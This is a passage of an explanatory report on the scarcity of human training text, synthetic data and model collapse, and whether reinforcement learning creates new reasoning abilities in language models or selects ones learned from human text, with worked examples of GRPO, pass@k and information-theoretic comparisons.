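Developers can also keep the amount of text fixed and make the model larger than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could match the improvement from up to 100 times more computing with unlimited text, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more computing. They expected progress to continue this way for another three to six years, at a slowing pace, before the gains ran out.

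### Private text and other media

Search engines do not reach most of what people write online. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook held about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, that all social media together held around 1,000 trillion, and that all messaging services together held around the same amount. Using all of this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also be a serious breach of privacy. The text is probably worse for training than the public web, and rival companies control different parts of it.

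Licensed text avoids the privacy problem when its owner agrees to the use, but developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much they gain from it. For example, The Decoder notes that DeepSeek's report on V4 does not name its datasets or any sources of licensed text.

Paying people to write more would not fill the gap either. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce about 70 trillion words in a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Paid writing makes more sense for small amounts of material that the web lacks.

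Computer code has helped models learn ordinary language. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of an English corpus with Python code and found that up to half the training tokens could be code without hurting results on language tasks. Adding code in effect doubled the supply of training data, although people wrote most of the code too.

Images and video would add training data, but perhaps little of the information that language models lack. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to 1,350 trillion, assuming 30 tokens per image or second of video. They thought this too little to change their forecast much. However, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that training on text and images together improved the model's abilities with both, so images may be worth adding even if they can't replace text.

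Genomics and astronomy produce far more data, perhaps the equivalent of a million trillion tokens. Much of it is repetitive or noisy, and nobody knows how much it would help a language model. Unlike the other sources, it does not mainly record what people wrote, said or chose to film.

### What a shortage would change

A shortage limits how much human text models rely on, because developers can't keep multiplying the amount they use. It may also push developers to seek new gains elsewhere. But it does not make a model's knowledge any less human in origin. A model that goes through an encyclopaedia four times still learned its contents from the people who wrote it, and better training methods extract more from each page. A shortage also does not guarantee that a substitute for human text exists.

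Nepali training text is already scarce. *Arkios* (2026) describes a bilingual model whose developers could find only about 4.18 billion tokens of usable public Nepali, not counting repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 200 million parameters. They trained a model about five times that size, repeating the Nepali text while using only part of the available English. They expected an even larger model to improve mostly in English, because it would have no more Nepali to learn from.

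## Training on text that models write

When good human text on a subject runs short, a developer can have a model write more. Such text makes up about 45 per cent of the K2-Horizon corpus, though this share depends on how developers count. K2-Horizon's pull-request documents, for example, combine programmers' code with a model's reasoning, so neither "human" nor "synthetic" fully describes them. The share also doesn't measure how much people contributed, because developers produce synthetic text in at least four ways.

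### Rewriting human documents

Suppose someone writes on a forum, "never mix bleach + vinegar, my cousin did and its chlorine gas!!" A developer gives the post to a model and asks for clear, encyclopaedic English. The model returns "Mixing bleach with vinegar releases chlorine gas, which is poisonous." The developer might also ask the model to rewrite the post as a question and answer. The developer then trains a new model on the results by ordinary next-token prediction.

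The rewriting model took the fact from the forum user and left out the cousin. It added the style and the word "poisonous", both of which it learned from other people's writing. This method needs human documents, though it can produce several versions of each one.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens to measure how much rewriting helps. With large training budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 per cent, and using a model larger than about 8 billion parameters to do the rewriting did not necessarily produce better training text.

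The original pages used a wider range of words, which may partly explain why models still needed them. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the web text was unfiltered. Some of the speed-up may have come from tidying pages that a commercial developer would have thrown away.

### Writing exercises from human seeds

A developer can also give a model a small piece of human material, called a seed, and ask for something new. Kang and colleagues took keywords from web pages and had a model write textbook chapters about them. Models trained only on these textbooks did clearly worse than models trained only on web text. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook the web-only models after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. A few keywords contain very little information, so nearly everything in these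 chapters must come from what the writing model already learned.

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, used whole questions, such as school mathematics problems, as seeds for new ones. A small model, the student, answered the questions. The researchers picked the 1,000 on which its answers were least certain and showed each to a stronger model, the teacher, which wrote a similar question and then a worked answer. The student trained on the new pairs, and the cycle repeated. For a fixed number of examples, this worked better than generating them all in advance. The new questions also resembled their seeds in difficulty, so the choice of seeds partly determined what the student trained on.

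Where a task has exact rules, models can do this step without people. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers to make 24, as in 13 × 8 − 10 × 8. To create a new puzzle, Kessler and colleagues had a model replace two of the numbers with unknowns, giving a × b − 10 × 8 = 24, and solve for them. The product a × b must be 104, so 4 and 26 would work. The equation guarantees that the new puzzle has a solution, and nobody has to write the puzzle or its solution. A task without exact rules, such as writing a believable letter of complaint to a landlord, has no comparable equation.

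### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, people often write the requests that the teacher model answers, but a model can write them too, so a developer can train the student without any human-written data. The student still learns indirectly from human text, because the teacher learned from it.

Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, tested how well examples written by a large model substitute for human ones. They had Llama 3 70B write short texts for tasks such as recognising the topic of a sentence or what a user wants from a voice assistant, in 11 languages including Welsh and Telugu. Each prompt contained ten human examples. With as few as 50 synthetic examples, smaller models did better on average than Llama 3 70B itself. But the large model had to classify without any examples, so part of the smaller models' advantage may have come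 from the human examples in the prompts.

The researchers then trained a small model on human-labelled examples instead. Up to about 100 examples, human and synthetic examples worked about equally well. After that, accuracy kept rising with more human examples but began to level off with synthetic ones. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 10 percentage points in languages with little or moderate amounts of text, and up to 5 points in English and German. Pecher and colleagues attribute the gap to less variety in the synthetic examples. They did not prompt the teacher for variety, so a better method might narrow the gap.

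### Training on a model's own output

A model can also learn from text it wrote itself, without a stronger model as its teacher. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a minimal version of this in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They gave base models only the marker that opens a document, had each one write about 5 million tokens, and trained it on that text for 40 passes without checking whether the text was correct.

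Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Chinese model, improved at reasoning, mathematics and programming after training on model-written text, but not after training on the same amount of ordinary public text. Some of these gains lasted, but with text written at the most random setting, its school mathematics score rose early and then fell back towards where it started. Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve at mathematics and got worse at programming. It gained a little on multiple-choice comprehension tests, where ordinary text often helped just as much.

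Alemohammad and colleagues think this training brings out abilities a model acquired in pretraining, and that Qwen had more mathematical ability to bring out. Qwen's own text helped it most. Text from a larger model of the same Qwen generation came second, ahead of text from a newer and more capable Qwen model, and LLaMA's text often did harm. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers did not measure what changed inside the models.

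The training also made models less able to reproduce human text word for word. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a documented training corpus, could reproduce about 540 passages from a test set before the training and about 34 afterwards. Its score on a school science test rose by about 2.5 points. A model can evidently lose the exact wording of human text and still keep the abilities it learned from that text.

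Filtering a model's output adds information the model may lack about which of its answers are right. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. A developer who keeps only the correct solutions can use these rare successes as training examples.

In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used this method before reinforcement learning. They started with 7,473 school mathematics problems and problem-solving strategies from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards from the goal. Llama 3.2-3B wrote 128 solutions for each pair of problem and strategy. Software discarded those with wrong final answers, and a reward model chose the one from the rest that best followed the strategy. The researchers then trained Llama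 on up to 64 different solutions per problem.

They measured pass@64, the probability that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem succeeds. These are the averages over six harder mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 46.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 44.2% |
| 16 solutions per problem, then reinforcement learning | 48.1% |
| 64 solutions per problem, then reinforcement learning | 47.6% |

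The extra stage turned a small loss into a small gain. One of the larger improvements was on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 16.9 to 23.3 per cent. That competition has only 30 problems, so the increase amounts to about two more problems solved.

The variety and correctness of the solutions both mattered. Training on 463 problems with 16 solutions each worked better than training on 7,408 problems with one solution each. When RRV and colleagues deliberately used solutions with wrong answers, the model ended up worse on all six benchmarks than with reinforcement learning alone. Solutions from QwQ-32B, a much stronger model, were less varied than Llama's own and led to a lower pass@64. A stronger model's solutions are therefore not always better for training, though the model trained in this comparison was small.

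People wrote the problems, the answer key, Pólya's book and most of what Llama first learned from, though not the solutions. Of the human-written material, the answer key is the easiest to replace, since a program can compute the answers to many mathematics problems.

### How repeated copying loses rare things

Training on a model's output becomes riskier when each new model is trained on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting decline model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare things disappear from the output first, and after enough generations the output barely resembles the original data.

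Imagine 1,000 human texts, of which 900 cover common topics and 100 each cover a different rare one. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts. Each rare topic has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per text, so the chance that it never comes up is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The next model trains only on the new texts and can't learn a topic that is missing from them. If this continues, the average number of rare topics falls as follows:

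| Generations of synthetic text | Rare topics left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

On average, rare topics still fill 100 of the 1,000 texts, but after ten generations each surviving topic comes up about six times as often as it did in the human texts. A larger batch would protect these topics, but not rarer ones. Real models also introduce errors because they have limited capacity and training is imperfect.

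Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small Meta model, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training on the real articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. When they trained later generations of the model only on text from the previous one, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. Keeping a random 10 per cent of the original data made the loss minor, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data. The researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which in itself favours common phrasing over rare phrasing.

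### Adding synthetic text without discarding human text

Developers don't have to throw away old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two approaches, replacing the old data with new synthetic data in each generation and adding the synthetic data to the old. In the example, adding data would keep the original 1,000 texts in the training set, so no topic could vanish from it. A rare topic missing from the first synthetic batch would still make up 1 in 2,000 texts and have a 39 per cent chance of returning in the next batch.

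Researchers trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the originals, the loss rose from generation to generation. When synthetic stories were added to the originals, the loss stayed level or fell. Replacing the originals with a growing amount of synthetic text still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the originals did not come just from having more data.

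For simple linear models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that the error stays bounded. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is proportional to n. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error added by generation i shrinks with 1/i². The total is then proportional to at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

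which stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in this experiment. So keeping a source richer than the small models' own output prevented collapse, and that source didn't have to be text that people had written directly.

Avoiding collapse is also a lower standard than matching human data. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model does worse than one trained only on real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that mixing in a small fixed share of real data does not stop collapse. Enough human data does prevent it, but how much is needed is still an open question.

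In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced some of the fastest collapses to a setting in the software that generates the text. A language model picks each token using random numbers. In the widely used program vLLM, fixing the starting point of the random sequence can give every text in a batch the same draws, which favour the same phrases in all of them. If the next generation reuses that starting point, the draws again favour those phrases, which training has already made more probable.

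With this setting, the share of distinct four-word sequences in the output of StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 98 to 15 per cent in three generations, but it was still 95 per cent when each generation had a new starting point. When Liu and Han gave each text its own starting point, the seven models that had quickly collapsed all kept their variety. But of the eight models they tested, five still drifted slowly and three became incoherent, even though their wording remained varied. The fault is also unlikely to explain the 2024 result, because Shumailov and colleagues did not draw tokens at random.

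Liu and Han studied models that learned repeatedly from their own text, whereas commercial developers mix sources and filter the results. Kang and colleagues trained models on synthetic text for a single round. They found no deterioration with rewritten documents, but mixtures containing synthetic textbooks did show patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts.

### Whether synthetic text replaces people

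Synthetic text extends the supply of human text and also contributes to new gains, as the experiments with rewriting and filtered solutions show. This could mean that people are becoming less important as a source of training data, or that models are still learning from people, but indirectly.

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, supports the second reading. Let W stand for facts about the world, D for human text and S for text written by a model trained on D. If the model has no other source of information about W, then

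I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rewriting the text or passing it through ten models can't raise the limit. When a teacher model contributes to S, its own training text belongs in D as well. An outside check is different, because running a program can reveal that it crashes even if nobody has ever written that down.

But the inequality limits only information, and a model can become more skilled without gaining any. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet someone who knows the rules may still play badly. Llama's 64 solutions to a school problem contained no new facts about the world, but they made the model better at mathematics. Some game-playing systems learn from self-play without any human games.

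The second-hand reading therefore best fits rewriting and distillation, and it also fits most seeded text. The replacement reading is strongest in mathematics and programming, where rules can generate problems and software can check answers. The evidence is mixed for minority languages. In experiments by Pecher and colleagues, synthetic examples helped most in languages with little text, but they also fell further behind human examples in those languages than in English and German.

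## Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or selects learned ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has made models much better at mathematics and programming without giving them human solutions to copy. But RLVR rewards attempts by a model that first learned to write by imitating people, and it may only make the model use its best existing methods more often. If so, the abilities behind these gains would still come mostly from human text.

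### One training step

Many developers use a form of RLVR called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose a model makes eight attempts to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99. In two attempts, it pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, which gives 25 pairs that each sum to 100, or 2,500 in total. In the other six, it adds the numbers one at a time and makes a mistake. A program compares each final answer with 2,500 and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

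The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The "advantage" of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Here r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training changes the model's parameters to raise

A₁ × log P(y₁ | x) + A₂ × log P(y₂ | x) + … + A₈ × log P(y₈ | x)

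where x is the problem and y₁ to y₈ are the attempts. Each log P is the same sum over tokens that imitation learning raises, but now the text comes from the model, and the advantage decides how hard to push and in which direction. The words that introduce the pairing trick become more probable, and the words that start a long addition become less so.

All tokens in an attempt get the same weight, so a correct line in a failed attempt loses some probability. The same line will also appear in successful attempts, and over many groups these errors partly cancel out. Most versions also limit how far one step can move the model. With a common limit of 20 per cent, a step stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.30 once it reaches 0.36.

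The weights depend on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large weight, but as in the bug example, the model learns nothing from a group with no successes, because every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance for a group of eight is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸. That is 99 per cent when p is 0.5, 7.7 per cent when p is 0.01 and 0.8 per cent when p is 0.001. So if the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it can learn from about one group in 125. It learns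 nothing directly from a problem it never solves, though training on other problems may make it able to solve that one.

### What base models can do with many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. The model may therefore be able to solve a problem that looks impossible in a single attempt. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to look for abilities that a base model already has but rarely shows.

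The ranking of two models can change with k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. For example, a base model might be able to solve 80 of 100 problems, each in 5 per cent of attempts, while a trained version can solve only 75 of them, but each in 60 per cent of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the base model would score 4 per cent and the trained model 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, they would score 80 and 75 per cent.

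*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. Models trained by reward did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

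In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
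| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became over four times as likely to solve a training problem at the first attempt, but the share of training problems it could solve at all fell slightly. This share does not always fall. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms after 150 steps or a similar amount of training, the models trained with each one scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, another set of competition problems. The results are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning did little to widen the range of problems the models could solve than that it generally narrows that range.

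A model could also reach the right answer by luck if it gets enough attempts. This is a risk on AIME, a competition for high-school students, because its answers are whole numbers below 1,000. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems. The results were similar for programming, where luck is much less likely to produce a correct answer because a program has to pass a set of tests.

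The starting model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In one range of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, which was about the same as for its own more typical solutions. They checked only two problems this way. But the base model's solutions already showed some of the habits that people associate with reinforcement learning. In one AIME solution, it calculated that a negative number of residents owned four items, wrote that this must be an error and tried again. Its second approach also failed, but its third gave the correct answer, 73.

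By contrast, a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained to imitate its solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Imitation can apparently add methods from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly used methods the model already had.

### Learning when to use a reasoning step

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the same difference inside models. They compared nine models trained to reason at length with the base models they came from. They sorted the sentences in the trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of move, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a smaller goal, by grouping the numbers the models computed internally while writing.

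For each kind of move, they then found a pattern that makes the base model perform the move when added to its internal activity. Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, the hybrid identifies the kind of move the trained model was making and adds the matching pattern to the base model's activity. If the base model can already perform the moves and only needs to learn when to use them, the hybrid should come close to the trained model's performance.

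For the four models trained by reward, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and trained models on three sets of mathematics problems, while steering only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. They closed about 11 per cent of the gap for models trained by distillation, and about 20 per cent for QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. Their control experiments support part of this. Choosing the kind of move at random closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap in the two pairs they tested, and replacing the patterns with random ones made the base model worse.

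However, the hybrid still relies on the trained model to decide where to intervene throughout. Results for larger models on harder problems were also weaker than the average. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 95.5 per cent on school word problems, nearly matching the trained model's 97.2. On MATH500, the base model scored 61.1, the hybrid 81.8 and the trained model 95.8, so about 40 per cent of the gap remained. The remaining gap could reflect new ability, or moves that 5 to 15 categories describe too crudely. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also come from a weakness in the method.

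### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case for new abilities is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained it with GRPO directly from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward correct answers and reasoning set out in the required format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts.

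The model improved without examples of human reasoning at this stage, so developers could replace those examples with reward, at least for a model of this size on problems with checkable answers. However, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same test, above the average human competitor.

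The increase from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent doesn't show whether R1-Zero learned to solve problems that its base model couldn't. If the base model had a 15.6 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, it would solve about 93 per cent of them at least once in 16 attempts, and training would only have needed to make it more reliable. If it always solved five of the 30 problems and never solved the rest, its average would be nearly the same, but most of the improvement would be on problems it couldn't solve before. Distinguishing these cases requires the base model's pass@k scores, which measure the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

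### Whether a new success means a new skill

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia claimed in *ProRL* (2025) that longer reinforcement learning can produce solutions that base models never find. They reported tasks that the trained model solved but the base model failed, however many attempts it had. Their published curves stop at 256 attempts, though, and many of the tasks seem to have needed long, multi-step answers.

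Long answers matter because the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 100 billion billion attempts, so no one would ever see it succeed. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem about 36 per cent of the time. A sceptic can still say that the model learned no new skill, because the base model could already get each step right sometimes.

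In principle, researchers could check this by giving the base model the correct steps up to each point in a solution and counting how often it takes the right next step. If it does so one time in ten at every point, reinforcement learning has made existing steps reliable. If it almost never takes one of the steps, even when given all the earlier ones, the trained model has probably learned something the base model lacked. A pass@k score for the whole problem can't distinguish these cases.

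But if the steps are small enough, the sceptic's argument would rule out any new ability. Every solution consists of tokens, and a base model gives every token some probability, so even a historic discovery would count as a selection from what the model could already write. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, and they base their conclusion on numbers of attempts that a laboratory can practically run. By that standard, a problem that the base model solves once in 100 billion billion attempts is outside its abilities.

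Reliability can also reasonably be called a skill. A pupil who gets each line of a 20-line calculation right one time in ten can't do the calculation, and a teacher who raised that rate to 95 per cent would have taught the pupil a great deal. The distinction between new and selected abilities is therefore partly a matter of degree, but it is still useful for asking where the steps came from. If a model learned all 20 steps from people's writing, it relies on people for those steps, even if nobody had ever combined them that way, though its ability to carry out the combination came from reward.

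A model that becomes more reliable at each step can also start to solve longer problems. If each step succeeds 10 per cent of the time, a two-step problem succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, which is enough for some groups to contain a success. If practice on such problems raises each step to 50 per cent, a five-step problem succeeds 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, even the 20-step problem succeeds in about 1 attempt in 87. A model could learn to solve long problems this way without seeing a solution to one, but only if the short problems require the same steps.

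### Helping a model past problems it cannot solve

Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a small amount of imitation. Their method gives a student model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The student imitates these solutions, then trains with GRPO on a wider set of problems. The researchers repeated this cycle three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

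On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the improved models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had not, but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

The worked solutions came from a stronger model, so the gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. A few dozen of them may be enough to make reinforcement learning work on problems where it otherwise fails, but Cai and colleagues did not report what the same solutions achieved without reinforcement learning.

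The gain may also be smaller than reported. After ordinary RLVR, the paper's Qwen2.5-7B solved 24.0 per cent of MATH500 at the first attempt, while Yue and colleagues reached 74.4 per cent with the same model and algorithm but different training problems. A newer 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.2 per cent before the training, whereas an older one of the same size scored 94.0 per cent in tests by Venhoff and colleagues. Something in the paper's set-up, such as a limit on answer length, may have held the models back, and part of the improvement could come from learning to cope with it. The paper also gives two different first-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-7B after the curriculum, 63.9 and 46.1 per cent.

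In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) placed two solved examples in front of half the training problems at first, then gradually reduced that share to zero, so that by the end the model had to solve problems without examples. One of their tests used Q, a programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code.

The starting model had already trained on Q text, but it solved none of the test problems, and only 3.1 per cent of its answers were valid Q. Ordinary GRPO raised valid answers to 89.1 per cent, but the model still solved only 5.0 per cent of the problems. When training also drew examples from a bank of 50 correct programs, the model solved 26.3 per cent. It saw no examples during the final test, so the improvement came from what it had learned in training.

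Even ordinary GRPO could start learning here when no program was fully correct, because the reward gave partial credit. A program that passed two of five tests earned 0.4, so a group could still contain better and worse attempts. A finer reward can therefore partly replace examples. But ordinary GRPO learned mainly to write valid code, and the examples helped much more with solving the problems.

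### Transfer between checked and open-ended tasks

If reward taught mathematics from scratch, a model would have to train on mathematics to improve at it. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics and rewarded for correct final answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat requests, and a reward model trained on preferences scored its replies without being given correct answers.

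| Training | MATH500 | AIME, 2024 to 2026 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on chat improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics, and each improved programming scores by about 24 points. Most of the gains on checkable tasks came from the first 1,000 prompts. Such broad gains from so little training are easier to explain if reward brought out abilities learned in pretraining than if it taught mathematics and programming separately. On MATH500, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20 per cent, so the gains went beyond tidier answers.

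Yin and colleagues found that models trained by reward beat the base model on AIME at every number of attempts up to 32, which they take as further evidence of better reasoning. This result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' finding that the base model often caught up only after many more attempts.

Transfer in the other direction, from checked answers to conversation, was much weaker. The chat-trained model won 61.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while no model trained only with checked answers won more than 35.1 per cent, including one trained on a broad range of subjects. Another developer's model, trained with checked answers on 46 times as many prompts, won 30.3 per cent. Performance generally improved as more of the training prompts were open-ended. Developers may therefore be able to get much of a model's improvement in mathematics without mathematical answer keys, but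 for conversation they still seem to need a reward model that has learned what people prefer.

### What small models leave unknown

Apart from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all the models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. With larger base models, reinforcement learning might work more by selecting abilities the model already has and less by creating new ones. Venhoff and colleagues found that their hybrids recovered more of the effect of distillation in larger models, which suggests that larger base models already have more of the reasoning skills they could learn from a teacher model.

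Frontier training could also create more new abilities than these experiments did. Yue and colleagues trained for hundreds of steps on problems where the model answers once and learns only whether it was right. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce methods that the base model lacks. The results of an agent's own actions, such as error messages, can convey much more information per token than a reward alone, which conveys very little.

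A direct test would give a frontier system's base model 1,000 attempts at each of 100 hard problems that the full system solves. Where the base model still failed, researchers could give it the opening steps of a correct solution and see which later step it fails to produce. Companies generally keep the base models of their strongest systems private, so outsiders can't run this test. For tasks that take an agent hours, 1,000 attempts would be expensive even for the companies.

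## Counting how much a model learns from imitation and from reward

Several writers have also compared imitation and reward by counting how much information each gives a model during training. By their counts, imitation gives thousands or even millions of times more. Yet training by reward has made models much better at mathematics and programming, and the writers disagree mostly about how both can be true.

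### Bits per token and bits per attempt

Information theory measures information in bits. An observer who gave an event probability p gains −log₂ p bits on learning that it happened, so learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit, and learning that a 1-in-1,000 event happened provides about ten.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this measure to training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). An untrained model chooses among some 100,000 possible tokens, so each token it reads carries about 16 bits. That falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. DeepSeek-R1's first version used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and at that length a reward carries less than one bit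 per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or more uses about a million tokens.

Dwarkesh Patel added in 2025 that most rewards carry much less than one bit, because a model that nearly always fails learns little from failing again. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

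When a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001), each success carries 10 bits and each failure 0.0014 bits, for an average of 0.011 bits per attempt. The table compares this with imitating a text of 100,000 tokens, which carries 300,000 bits at 3 bits per token.

| Success rate | Bits from the reward for a 100,000-token attempt | Bits from imitation for each bit from reward |
|---|---|---|
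| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 26 million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 3.7 million |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 640,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 300,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.47 | 640,000 |

Patel illustrates the worst case with an untrained model completing "The sky is". Under imitation, the model learns at once that the next word was "blue", whereas under reward it guesses "halcyon" and learns only that this was wrong. With 100,000 equally likely tokens, it would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95 per cent chance of finding the right one. So pretraining has to make a model fairly good at a task before reward can teach it much. Reward's disadvantage shrinks when fewer answers are possible. On a true-or-false question, learning that one answer is wrong reveals that the other is right, so reward carries as much information as imitation.

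### What the comparison leaves out

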